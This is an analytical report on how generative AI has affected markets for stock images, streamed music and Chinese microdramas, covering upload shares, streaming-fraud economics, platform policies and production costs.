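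AI has probably taken some revenue from self-published genre novelists, but the size of the loss is uncertain. A stronger test would compare their books with similar ones that AI could not compete with. The market for stock images has allowed this kind of comparison.

### A natural experiment in stock images

In December 2022, a large stock-image site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It excluded editorial pictures and those showing real brands because of copyright worries, so a search for "tennis ball" could start to return AI images, but one for "Starbucks" mostly could not. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists and treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in markets open to AI images with the change in the 395 branded ones. This cancels out anything that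 affected the whole site equally, such as a fall in demand for stock pictures.

Every image on the site costs the same, so the study can't show how AI affects prices. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price for each image a buyer uses.

Goldberg and Lam's revised estimates appear in an abstract in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

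| Effect on markets open to AI images | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the regression results from logarithms into percentages. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) and the paper's own introduction both give 78% more images and 39% more sales. These figures are the logarithms read as percentages, so they understate the growth.

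Some estimates changed a lot between versions, but their directions stayed the same. Buyers wanted the AI images and bought more pictures in total, while sales of human images fell by more than a quarter. For a market that had 100 sales before, the newer figures imply 182 afterwards, 72 of human images and 110 of AI images. About a quarter of the AI sales would have replaced human ones (40% on the older figures), and the rest would have come from extra demand.

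The sales figures are approximate, because Goldberg and Lam can see only whether an image has ever sold. They argue that the number of images sold at least once is close to the total number of sales, because buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used. This count would not show a change in repeat sales of the most popular images.

The branded markets are also an imperfect control group. Before the change, 82% of new images in those markets sold, compared with 24% in the others. Some photographers may also have switched to the branded markets, for example from tennis balls to shopfronts, which would raise output there and make the decline elsewhere look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they chose different comparison markets to reduce this problem. The study is still better evidence of cause than either book study, because a rule determined where AI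 could compete.

A drop in the number of artists working without AI doesn't necessarily mean that fewer artists are working, because some may have started using AI. Others left or cut back before the policy took effect, and output without AI fell by about 14% in the first six months after the announcement.

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. By this measure, new images improved on average, and so did those made without AI, which suggests that the human artists who left were the weaker ones. The newer estimates of the improvement are 10% overall and 2% for images made without AI.

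Their view of AI's effect on variety has become less favourable. In 2025 they emphasised that AI images differed from the site's existing images and that the range of images had widened. In the newer abstract they add that AI images cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit the images' value, and that human artists have moved into niches. The range can widen even though AI images cluster, if they fill a new area of the market and then crowd it.

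Markets for pictures of people attracted more AI images than other markets, but human artists' output fell less there, by about 17% compared with 23% elsewhere. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam think this may have given photographers a way to distinguish their work. In some small, specialised markets, production switched almost entirely to AI.

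The effect also depended on the type of work on Pixiv, where Kim and colleagues studied established artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a popular image generator launched, illustrators posted less, and their illustrations lost bookmarks, which artists rely on to attract paying fans. Comic artists' posting changed much less, because a comic needs the same characters and style in every panel and image models were bad at that. Newer models are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists have probably lost some of that protection.

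## Why are half of new tracks AI-generated and so few streams?

Deezer, a French music streaming service, regularly counts both the AI tracks it receives and how many streams they get. No large service does the same for books or images. Since January 2025, Deezer has checked new uploads with a detector that looks for traces music generators leave in the sound. By mid-2026, about half of new tracks were entirely AI-generated. They drew 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged most of those streams to be fraudulent.

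### Counting the tracks

The table gives Deezer's figures for fully AI-generated tracks. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026) report most of the earlier figures, and the latest come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

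| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI uploads grew ninefold in 17 months, while other uploads stayed at around 90,000 a day (the dip in September 2025 may just reflect rounding). So far, AI music seems to have added to what people release rather than replaced it, though the other uploads include AI-assisted songs and any AI tracks the detector missed. Deezer says it misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Those are the company's own figures, and tracks from new or obscure generators could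 be harder to detect.

Growth may have slowed since June. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement from October, still gives a figure of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day and says that they pass half of uploads only on peak days. It also says that Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. Deezer detected 13.4 million of those in 2025, which leaves nearly 120,000 a day for 2026, more than any daily figure it has published. The detector has probably also been finding older uploads.

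Apple Music has a similar gap between supply and listening. Apple Music vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are "100% AI" but get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider. Spotify has published no percentage, but its head of music policy, Sam Duboff, called engagement with such tracks "minimal" in September 2025, according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*.

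Comparing half of uploads with 2% of streams exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the uploads are all new while the streams cover everything ever released. In the United States, music less than 18 months old gets about a quarter of listening. Most new human tracks also go nearly unheard. The data company Luminate counted 202 million tracks on streaming services in 2024, and 87% of them had 1,000 plays or fewer that year.

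Fraud widens the gap further. If AI tracks draw 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks is 0.3% of all streams. Even if all of it went to recent tracks, it would make up little more than 1% of listening to recent music, although nearly half of new tracks are AI-generated. The 0.3% is approximate because it combines Deezer's upper figure for fake streams in 2025 (85%) with the middle of its 2026 range for AI's share of streams (2%).

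The share of streams is rising, though. It was about 0.5% in September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, so it has at least doubled in under a year. Deezer's figures don't show how much of the increase came from human listeners.

### How a royalty pool pays for fake listening

Most streaming services pay for music out of a royalty pool like Kindle Unlimited's, with plays in place of pages. Each month the service adds up its income from subscriptions and advertising, keeps roughly a third and puts the rest into the pool. It counts the plays that last at least 30 seconds. Each rights holder receives a share of the pool equal to its share of those plays, and passes some of it on to the musicians. If the pool is P and there are S plays in total, a track with s plays earns

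P × s/S

Under this formula, a subscriber's fee doesn't go specifically to the musicians that subscriber plays. Someone who plays 2,000 songs a month directs twenty times as much money as someone who plays 100, though both pay the same fee. A bot can play music all day, so a single account can direct far more money from the pool than it pays in.

Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, did this on a large scale. According to the US indictment, he estimated in 2017 that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, they would earn $3,307 a day. That is about $95 a month per account, when a subscription cost around $10 a month.

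Fake plays were hard to hide because an unknown song with millions of plays attracts attention. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) explains that AI gave fraudsters enough songs to spread the plays thinly. Across 200,000 songs, Smith's 661,440 daily plays come to about three each. Prosecutors originally alleged that the scheme took more than $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty in 2026, and *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (Venable, 2026) puts the fraudulent royalties at more than $8 million.

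The next table divides a $1 million pool using the same 2% and 85%, assuming for simplicity that all plays of human tracks are genuine.

| Plays | Share of all plays | Payment if every play counts | Payment if the service removes fake plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tracks | 98% | $980,000 | $996,948 |
| AI tracks, real listeners | 0.3% | $3,000 | $3,052 |
| AI tracks, bots | 1.7% | $17,000 | $0 |

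A service that catches the bots returns almost all of the $17,000 to human musicians. Real listeners direct the remaining $3,000 or so to AI tracks, which isn't fraud. Unplayed tracks earn nothing, so the 90,000 uploads a day affect musicians' streaming income much less than the plays do.

Deezer also pays a much lower royalty rate on a user's plays after the first 1,000, McEvoy writes. At half a cent each, those first 1,000 plays earn $5, less than a month's subscription. Services could go further and divide each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played, so that no bot account could generate more in royalties than its subscription fee. Stolen accounts would still be profitable under either rule, since the fraudster doesn't pay for them.

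Most streaming fraud doesn't seem to involve AI music. Deezer found that 8% of its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, the fake AI streams would make up less than a third of the fraudulent total.

A widely repeated estimate of the losses is plausible for streaming fraud of every kind, but it looks too high for AI tracks alone. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that fraudsters take "a billion dollars minimum" from the industry's pools each year. Hayduk reasoned from Deezer's finding that 18% of uploads were AI-generated, but uploads earn nothing unless a person or bot plays them. If the figures in the table applied everywhere and no service caught any bots, AI tracks would divert about $375 million of the $22.1 billion that streaming brought in during 2025.

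### Why people upload so many

Deezer says that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. Its evidence is that most streams of these tracks are fraudulent, but that doesn't show why most of the tracks were uploaded. A few fraudsters could generate nearly all of the plays while a much larger number of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

Uploading a song costs so little that people hardly need a reason to do it. In 2025 Suno, the most popular music generator, sold a $10 monthly plan that covered about 500 songs, or two cents each, and a distributor such as DistroKid charged about $25 a year to send an unlimited number to the streaming services. At a third of a cent a play, six plays pay for a two-cent song. Since 2024 Spotify has made it harder to recover that cost by paying only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the past year. Some uploaders also make songs just over 30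 seconds long to collect as many paid plays as possible in an hour. Spotify's spam filter checks for this, mass uploads and duplicates, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

Most AI songs never reach a streaming service. *Apple Music implements AI transparency tags to identify AI‑generated content* (Baldin, 2026) cites a *Billboard* report from November 2025 that Suno was producing seven million songs a day. Deezer was then receiving 50,000 AI tracks a day, so at most about one Suno song in 140 was uploaded there. People presumably make the rest for themselves or their friends, or discard them while trying to get a better one.

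### What the services do about it

No large streaming service bans AI music outright, but they differ on whether to label it, recommend it or pay for it. Houghton (2026) compares several of them in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) also covers the music shop Bandcamp, and Schmahl (2026) covers Apple and Beatport, a dance music shop, in *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs With "Made With AI" Tag*.

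| Service | Policy on AI music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags fully AI-generated music and never recommends it; pays for genuine plays |
| Spotify | Badges AI personas and leaves them out of recommendations by default; pays for genuine plays |
| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to disclose AI use; plans a "Made With AI" label for late 2026; no automatic exclusion |
| Amazon Music | Relies on checks by distributors before a track arrives |
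| YouTube Music | Introduced AI labels in autumn 2026 |
| Tidal | Pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Bandcamp, Beatport | Ban fully AI-generated tracks |

Deezer has tightened its policy twice in 2026. In July it said it would delete AI tracks that fraudsters had used, and any that nobody had played for six months. In October it announced a setting, due before the end of the year, that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results.

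Spotify uses a different criterion. Its "AI Persona" badge, introduced in September 2026, marks artists whose public identity seems to be a realistic AI-generated person, and Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". A real person who generates entire albums and uploads them under their own name doesn't get one, so the badge addresses deception but does little about dilution. Listeners can learn how such an album was made only if its maker fills in the voluntary AI credits.

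Spotify also said in October 2026 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" and taken over 50 million out of recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). The spam includes duplicates and other junk that can be made without AI, though some headlines call all of these tracks AI songs. Spotify had already announced the removal of 75 million tracks in September 2025, so that number may not be new. Spotify admits that AI detection "has limitations" and combines it with other signals, such as upload patterns and listener responses.

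The record industry has proposed its own labels. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a song with an AI lead vocal would count as AI-generated, while a lower-case "ai" would mark an AI-assisted song that is substantially the work of people. Many songs fall near the border between the two categories because people often write the lyrics themselves and use a model for the singing.

### Taste or exclusion?

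Deezer says AI tracks get a low share of streams because it keeps them out of recommendations and playlists. If so, the low share is poor evidence that people dislike AI music.

Apple has not automatically excluded AI tracks from recommendations, yet they get less than 0.5% of its listening, about the same as the 0.15 to 0.45% that seems to be genuine on Deezer. This suggests that exclusion isn't the main reason AI tracks get so few streams, since otherwise we would expect Apple's share to be clearly higher. The comparison is rough, as Apple hasn't explained how it measures listening, and its editors may well pass over AI music without a rule requiring it.

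Surveys suggest that interest in AI music is falling. Luminate found that opinion of it grew more negative between May and November 2025, although about a third of people were indifferent (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). But people's survey answers don't always match their listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

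That figure is compatible with AI music's 0.3% share of listening. If each saved track had an independent 0.3% chance of being AI-generated, a person with 280 saved tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one. So AI music has reached most listeners but takes up little of their listening time.

Obscurity probably explains the low number of streams better than taste or exclusion does. An AI track usually has no fans, concerts or marketing behind it, and human tracks in that position get few plays too. Spotify could now test how much recommendation matters by comparing the streams of AI personas before and after September 2026, when it stopped recommending them by default.

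### AI acts with an audience

A few AI acts have found real listeners. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band whose members do not exist, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. Its creators circulated AI-generated photographs of the supposed members, which started an argument about disclosure (Fortune, 2026). Much of the audience came out of curiosity, and the monthly figure includes anyone who plays a single song.

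Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, is a better example of lasting appeal. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs. In the autumn of 2025 Monet entered *Billboard*'s Adult R&B Airplay chart, which depends on radio stations choosing to play a song, and Jones signed a record deal after offers reportedly reached $3 million. Because Jones writes the lyrics, Monet's success is better evidence of what a talented lyricist can do with a model than of what a model can do alone.

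A high chart position doesn't always mean a large audience. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI country act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart with only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads. A folk-pop song by the AI singer Jacub had a much larger audience in Sweden, with about five million Spotify streams by January 2026, when the industry body that runs the official Swedish chart barred it. *Billboard* now uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks in its charts.

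A few hits among a very large number of little-played songs are what the random-draw model predicts.

### Selling to makers instead of listeners

The companies that sell music generators earn far more than the songs made with them. According to Baldin, Suno has had more than 100 million users and has two million paying users. Its co-founder Mikey Shulman put annualized revenue at $300 million in February 2026. If genuine listening to AI tracks made up 0.3% of all streaming, as the Deezer figures suggest, it would have earned about $66 million worldwide in 2025. Most of the money in AI music seems to come from people who enjoy making songs, and their spending doesn't necessarily take money from recorded music.

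The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The parties disclosed some of the terms but not the amounts paid. Udio would become a closed service whose users cannot take their songs elsewhere. Suno would train new models on licensed music, let only paying users download songs, and cap their downloads. Warner's artists can choose whether to let users generate music with their voices and likenesses.

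The limits on downloads may matter more to other musicians than the licence fees. Songs that cannot leave Udio never reach Spotify, so they take nothing from its royalty pool. Suno's deal only caps downloads, so fewer of its songs can reach Spotify, but some still will. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno. Houghton's site, Hypebot, reports that they have sued DistroKid to find out how much AI music it distributes.

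### Forecasts of lost income

The best-known forecast comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. The study concluded that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue would be "at risk" by 2028, a loss of about €4 billion in that year. It assumed that the law would not change and that AI music would by then take about 20% of streaming services' music revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license background music for films, advertisements and videos.

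So far, the streaming half of the forecast looks much too high. AI music's share would have to grow fortyfold in less than three years to get from Apple's 0.5% of listening to 20% of revenue. Streaming services would also have to allow that growth, but Deezer and Spotify are making AI music harder to find. Their policies could change, particularly if a service saw cheap AI music as a way to pay less for human music.

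CISAC benefits from a large number because it campaigns for AI companies to pay its members. Deezer, which took part in the study and quotes it in its announcements, sells its detector to other companies. Streaming services also have reason to stress how little people listen to AI music, because this reassures the labels whose catalogues they need.

The forecast for music libraries is more plausible. A video-maker who needs two minutes of calm piano is in much the same position as someone buying a stock image, and AI images did take sales from human ones. Someone who generates a backing track for a video no longer pays for a licence, but the track may never appear on Deezer, so streaming data can't show whether library composers are losing sales in the same way.

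## How far have the costs of film and television fallen?

A song or a novel takes little besides a few people's time, but a film or television series also needs actors, crews, sets and equipment, so there is far more money to save. In China, AI has cut the cost of making microdramas, serials of very short episodes for phones, by roughly 70% to 95%. Executives at the large American studios report gains of 5% to 10%, and only on particular tasks.

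### A flood of microdramas

A typical microdrama has about 100 episodes of a minute or two each, so the whole series runs about as long as a feature film. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted around 128,000 new microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026). About 122,000 of them, or over 95%, were AI-made. In the whole of 2025, only about 33,000 microdramas of any kind came out.

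The figures for later in the year conflict. Cao Shumin, who heads China's broadcasting regulator, said that about 550,000 titles appeared in the first ten months and that more than 94% were AI-made, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). But the association found that AI's share fell to 64% in the second quarter. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, calculated that if the association is right, the ten-month share cannot exceed 83%, even if every title since June was AI-made. Xu suspects the two bodies classify animated dramas differently. The regulator's figure looks more plausible, because the association's would mean 86,000 live-action dramas in three months, more than twice the total number of microdramas in 2025. Xu found no published definition from either body, so both counts may include AI-assisted dramas as well as fully AI-generated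 ones.

AI and the loss of guaranteed funding both contributed to the slump in live-action production in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also runs Hongguo, a free microdrama app. In 2025 it spent 2.5 billion yuan supporting producers, with guaranteed payments of 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). It withdrew the guarantees from mid-tier live-action producers in February 2026, the same month it launched Seedance 2.0, a model that generates realistic video. Sixth Tone also attributes the slump to both causes.

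### What a minute costs

The most commonly quoted cost of an AI microdrama is under 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) for 100 minutes. It comes from a Beijing producer, who told Caixin that larger companies in Hangzhou could make one for that amount in three to seven days. A live-action microdrama in 2025 needed a crew of nearly 40 and cost 300,000 to 400,000 yuan, so the AI version would be about 94% cheaper.

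Other estimates show smaller savings. A producer interviewed by China Daily (2026) put the cost of a modern drama made with AI at just over 100,000 yuan, about 70% less than filming it, and an AI costume drama at 200,000 to 300,000. Xu cites 50,000 to 100,000 yuan with AI and 500,000 to a million without. An official in one production district told the World Internet Conference (2026) that live-action costs range from 300,000 to 800,000 yuan for a 100-episode series.

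The next table compares costs per minute. The figures for longer animation come from Xinhua's *제작비 90% 줄었지만 적자 면한 작품 1.3%...中 AI 영상, '콘텐츠 본질'로 돌파구* (2026), and the cost of *Stranger Things* comes from Lake's *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (2025).

| Production | Reported cost | Yuan per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest AI microdramas | under 20,000 yuan for 100 minutes | under 200 |
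| *Guixu*, an AI science-fiction series by one person | about 200,000 yuan for 96 minutes | about 2,000 |
| Live-action microdrama, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 yuan for about 100 minutes | 3,000–4,000 |
| *Later Journey to the West*, a long AI drama | about 27 million yuan | about 20,000 |
| Television animation of similar quality | | about 500,000 |
| Animated feature film | | about 1 million |
| *Stranger Things*, season four | $30 million an episode | about 2.3 million |

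The cost of AI video varies a hundredfold, depending on how much care and computing its makers put into it. *Later Journey to the West* cost at least five times as much per minute as a live-action microdrama, but 4% of the figure Xinhua reports for comparable television animation. The comparison with television animation is fair only if viewers would find the two equally good.

Competition has pushed the price of making the cheapest titles close to the cost of computing. Caixin reports that contract producers used to charge 800 to 1,000 yuan a minute and now charge as little as 200. One director said generating the video accounts for more than 95% of the cost of an AI short drama.

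### What the low figures leave out

Some advertised costs cover only the computing. The makers of *Huo Qubing*, an AI short about a Han dynasty general, became famous for spending 3,000 yuan on it. That sum leaves out the wages of a 20-member crew, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*. The head of the team told Xinhua for *단 3명이 65만원으로 작품 한 편 뚝딱* (2026) that the crew generated 1,700 images to get 90 usable shots. People then did much of the editing by hand and filmed some of the close-ups with a camera.

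Several companies that tried AI concluded that its low cost was an illusion, according to CNR's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026). The same settings produce a different picture each time, so staff keep regenerating a shot until it is good enough. Some of these companies went back to filming about 90% of each new drama. A Hangzhou producer that films actors and adds AI afterwards saves nearly 60% on effects and locations, but after five or six days of shooting it spends 15 to 30 days on the AI work.

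Xinhua reports that producers now spend far more on advertising and buying traffic than on production, and that marketing sometimes takes more than 80% of revenue. Suppose a producer spends 350,000 yuan on filming a drama and another 350,000 yuan on promoting it. Making the drama with AI for 20,000 yuan would cut the production cost by 94% but the total cost by only 47%.

### Who watches them

AI dramas made up over 95% of new titles in the first quarter of 2026 but drew only about 4% of plays. Xu found the 4% figure in a Chinese commentary on the association's guide, which refers to "core plays" without defining the term, and treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Plays of older dramas, nearly all of them live-action, may also have lowered AI's share. But other data show a similar pattern. Around the Spring Festival holiday, there were about 50 times as many AI dramas as live-action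 ones, yet the live-action dramas drew 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title.

AI dramas made up 38 of the top 100 microdramas of January 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined*. This fits with a 4% share of plays only if the live-action dramas in the chart had far larger audiences, or if the chart ranks titles by something other than plays.

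Very few AI dramas become hits. Xinhua reports that only 1.3% reach 50 million plays, which the analytics firm DataEye treats as the break-even point, and that the rest lose money. But the break-even point depends on a drama's costs, which vary widely. If 50 million plays recover the cost of a 100,000-yuan drama, a 20,000-yuan drama needs only 10 million, leaving promotion aside. Many cheap dramas with fewer than 50 million plays may therefore have covered their costs. Still, producers often reckon that one hit in ten titles will pay for the rest, and at 1.3% they would need to make about 77 titles to get one.

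The biggest successes support the idea that some people had good stories but no means of filming them. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which a modern military unit lands in medieval China, has had more than four billion views across 1,000 episodes. Its team of six includes a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. Its lead planner, aged 54, only began learning to make AI video in March.

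DataEye estimates that AI dramas took in 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026. The association counted about 224,000 AI dramas released in that period, so revenue averaged roughly 100,000 yuan per title, though some of it presumably went to platforms and older titles. That average is close to what a typical AI drama costs to make and promote, as the free-entry model predicts. DataEye forecasts 40 billion yuan for the full year, which implies that average monthly revenue will be about 40% lower after May.

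Forty billion yuan would be about a third of the 120 billion that the whole microdrama market should earn this year, according to *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026). A third of revenue is much more than 4% of plays, and the two figures cover different periods and probably different titles, so the true level of demand could fall anywhere in a wide range. Both shares are far below AI's share of output.

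### iQiyi bets on AI

As Ang reports in *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (2026), the Chinese streaming service iQiyi announced in April 2026 that it would turn its Netflix-like app into a social media platform for AI-generated content. In September its founder and chief executive, Gong Yu, said the company was going "all in on AI" because conventional film and television is "simply too expensive", according to Yicai Global's *China’s iQIYI Bets on AI, Decentralized Ecosystem to Drive Growth*. Gong said one film or series costs at least tens of millions of yuan.

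The AI strategy has not yet stopped iQiyi's decline. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was six billion yuan, 10% lower than a year before, and membership income was the lowest since 2020, according to Huxiu's *爱奇艺，再不努力就退了* (2026). The shares fell by 18% to $0.68 on the day of the results. By then they had closed below one dollar for 25 trading days in a row, and Nasdaq issues a delisting warning after 30. Revenue had been falling since 2024, so the AI strategy did not start the decline. Viewers have been moving to free microdramas. In July and August people spent 3.8 times as long on the microdrama app Hongguo as on iQiyi and its two main rivals combined.

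iQiyi has cut its costs. Content spending fell by 13%, and the company made a small operating profit of 25 million yuan on its adjusted measure, as 冬晔 reports in *爱奇艺重回Non-GAAP运营盈利* (2026). But it has also begun paying more producers a share of revenue instead of a fixed sum in advance. This shifts the risk of a flop to the producer and would save money without AI.

iQiyi's AI films have made a promising start on a small scale. The company released eight in the quarter. Three of them, based on its established supernatural series *Soul Ferry*, took in more than 14 million yuan, or about 0.2% of the company's quarterly revenue, and each recovered its production cost within a week. Most of the roughly 20 long dramas iQiyi has in production combine filmed actors with AI.

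### Where a Hollywood budget goes

Studios rarely publish detailed budgets, but press estimates for *Spider-Man 2* (2004) break down the costs of a $200 million film. The last column shows what AI can plausibly reduce.

| Line | Estimated cost | Scope for AI savings |
|---|---|---|
| Story rights | $20 million | none, as the owner sets the price |
| Script, producers and director | $35 million | some time in planning and rewriting |
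| Cast | $30 million | extras and dubbing, but not stars' fees |
| Production, including crew, sets and locations | $45 million | fewer locations, shooting days and reshoots |
| Visual effects | $65 million | large, if quality is high enough |
| Music | $5 million | small in any case |

Marketing a film of this size can cost another $100 million or more. AI makes trailers and posters cheaper to produce, but most of the money buys advertising space. Studios also have overheads, such as offices, executives and lawyers, which AI reduces only to the extent that it replaces office work.

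If AI halved the effects bill and cut production costs by a quarter, the film would cost $44 million less. That is 22% of its budget, or 15% of the total with $100 million of marketing included. Even if effects and production became free, the budget would fall by only 55%.

### Savings on actual productions

Most of Hollywood's public examples of using generative AI involve single scenes. Netflix first used AI-generated footage in the finished version of an original series in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction drama. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that the team finished a shot of a collapsing building ten times faster than it could have with conventional tools. A saving on one shot barely changes a series' budget, but it may let a cheaper series include a scene it would otherwise have left out.

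In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026), the producer David Bianchi says that a clip lasting three minutes and 38 seconds took 1,200 renders, about $2,500 in fees and more than 200 hours of work by a team of four. At $50 an hour, the labour would bring the total to about $12,500. Bianchi said that filming the clip conventionally would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million. Such comparisons exaggerate the money saved, because hardly anyone would have paid that much for a clip of this length.

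Early box-office results are poor. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its makers bill as China's first AI feature film for cinemas, opened on 23 October 2026 and had grossed 1.8 million yuan by 11 November, according to Xinhua. That is about 45,000 tickets at 40 yuan each. Its producer, Bona Film Group, calls it an experiment and is making another. Cinemas usually charge the same for every film, so a cheaply made film has no price advantage there. *Soul Ferry*, by contrast, reached people who already subscribed to iQiyi and knew the name.

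### Forecasts for the studios

The investment bank Morgan Stanley, in *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025), estimated that generative AI could cut major media companies' programming costs by about 10% and film and television producers' costs by as much as 30%. The bank expected companies to spend much of any savings. Its analyst Benjamin Swinburne thought that top talent would probably get paid more and that budgets for sports rights would rise.

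The consultancy McKinsey interviewed more than 20 media leaders for *What AI could mean for film and TV production*. The leaders reported potential productivity gains of 5% to 10% in specific uses, mainly in development and planning, where AI helps show what a scene will look like. Filming lagged behind. The interviews seem to predate the video models of 2026, so the gains may be larger now. McKinsey estimates that AI could affect about $10 billion of US spending on original content in 2030, roughly a fifth of the total. If AI halved the cost of that work, total spending would fall by about 10%.

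McKinsey expects distributors to keep most of the savings. Seven buyers account for 84% of US content spending, and they can see producers' budgets, so they can demand lower prices when costs fall. But competition from cheap video could cost distributors more than they gain. McKinsey estimates that distributors would lose $13.2 billion in revenue if open platforms such as YouTube took another 5% of the hours Americans spend watching film and television. That is more than the $10 billion of spending that AI might affect.

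Morgan Stanley and McKinsey both have clients in the industry and a reason to make AI sound important. Morgan Stanley's bankers seek work from media companies, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and drew on its own work with video companies for the report. However, McKinsey's figure for current gains is modest.

Sceptics think budgets depend more on competition than on the price of tools. Jennifer Turner, a former Sony television executive, told Lake that the streaming services had driven up the cost of rights, talent and scale to win subscribers. Rob Rosenberg, formerly of the cable network Showtime, said the services sometimes paid ten times what they needed to. Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, thought producers of expensive film and television "can't really depend on AI too much".

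Stars' fees are one reason to take this argument seriously. A studio pays a star for the audience they attract, and rival studios bid the fee up towards what that audience is worth. If AI makes the rest of the film cheaper, the star still attracts as many people, and studios can afford to bid more. Studios may also spend the savings on making films look better, as they did with computer-generated imagery. The sceptics' case is weaker for companies under pressure to cut spending, such as iQiyi, which has used its savings to reduce its losses.

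### Why microdramas became so much cheaper

Microdramas had few of the costs that AI cannot reduce. Caixin reports that actors in leading or supporting roles earned 800 to 1,500 yuan a day, so most of the budget paid for the kind of filming that a video model can replace. By contrast, the rights, script, producers, director and cast of *Spider-Man 2* cost $85 million.

The viewers also tolerate more flaws. Caixin describes the core audience as people over 40 in smaller cities who care mainly about the story's emotional effect, and they watch on a small screen. Executives told McKinsey that AI footage often falls short of the standards for expensive productions. A studio that has spent $200 million on a film is unlikely to risk a distracting AI-generated face in the climax to save a small part of the budget.

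Continuity is a bigger obstacle for AI video than total length, since a microdrama can run as long as a feature. AI clips mostly last 5 to 15 seconds, and a character's face or the position of a prop can change from one to the next, according to Xinhua. Viewers have less time to notice these changes in a microdrama, which stops every minute or two. A film has to hold their attention for two hours on a large screen, with long takes and slow changes of expression that models still handle badly.

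Rights are cheaper in China as well. Chinese companies buy permanent use of an ordinary person's face for 100 to 1,500 yuan, according to CNR. Ang cites looser copyright rules as another reason AI video has spread rapidly in Asia. Union contracts also limit American studios' use of digital performers. Such rules affect Chinese companies when they expand abroad. ByteDance suspended the worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0 amid disputes with Hollywood and Japanese rights holders, according to Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). Hollywood studios are also cautious because they expect to earn money from a film for decades and need a secure copyright. The producer Lori McCreary told McKinsey that she now has to ask whether a writer used AI on a script and document the human contribution.

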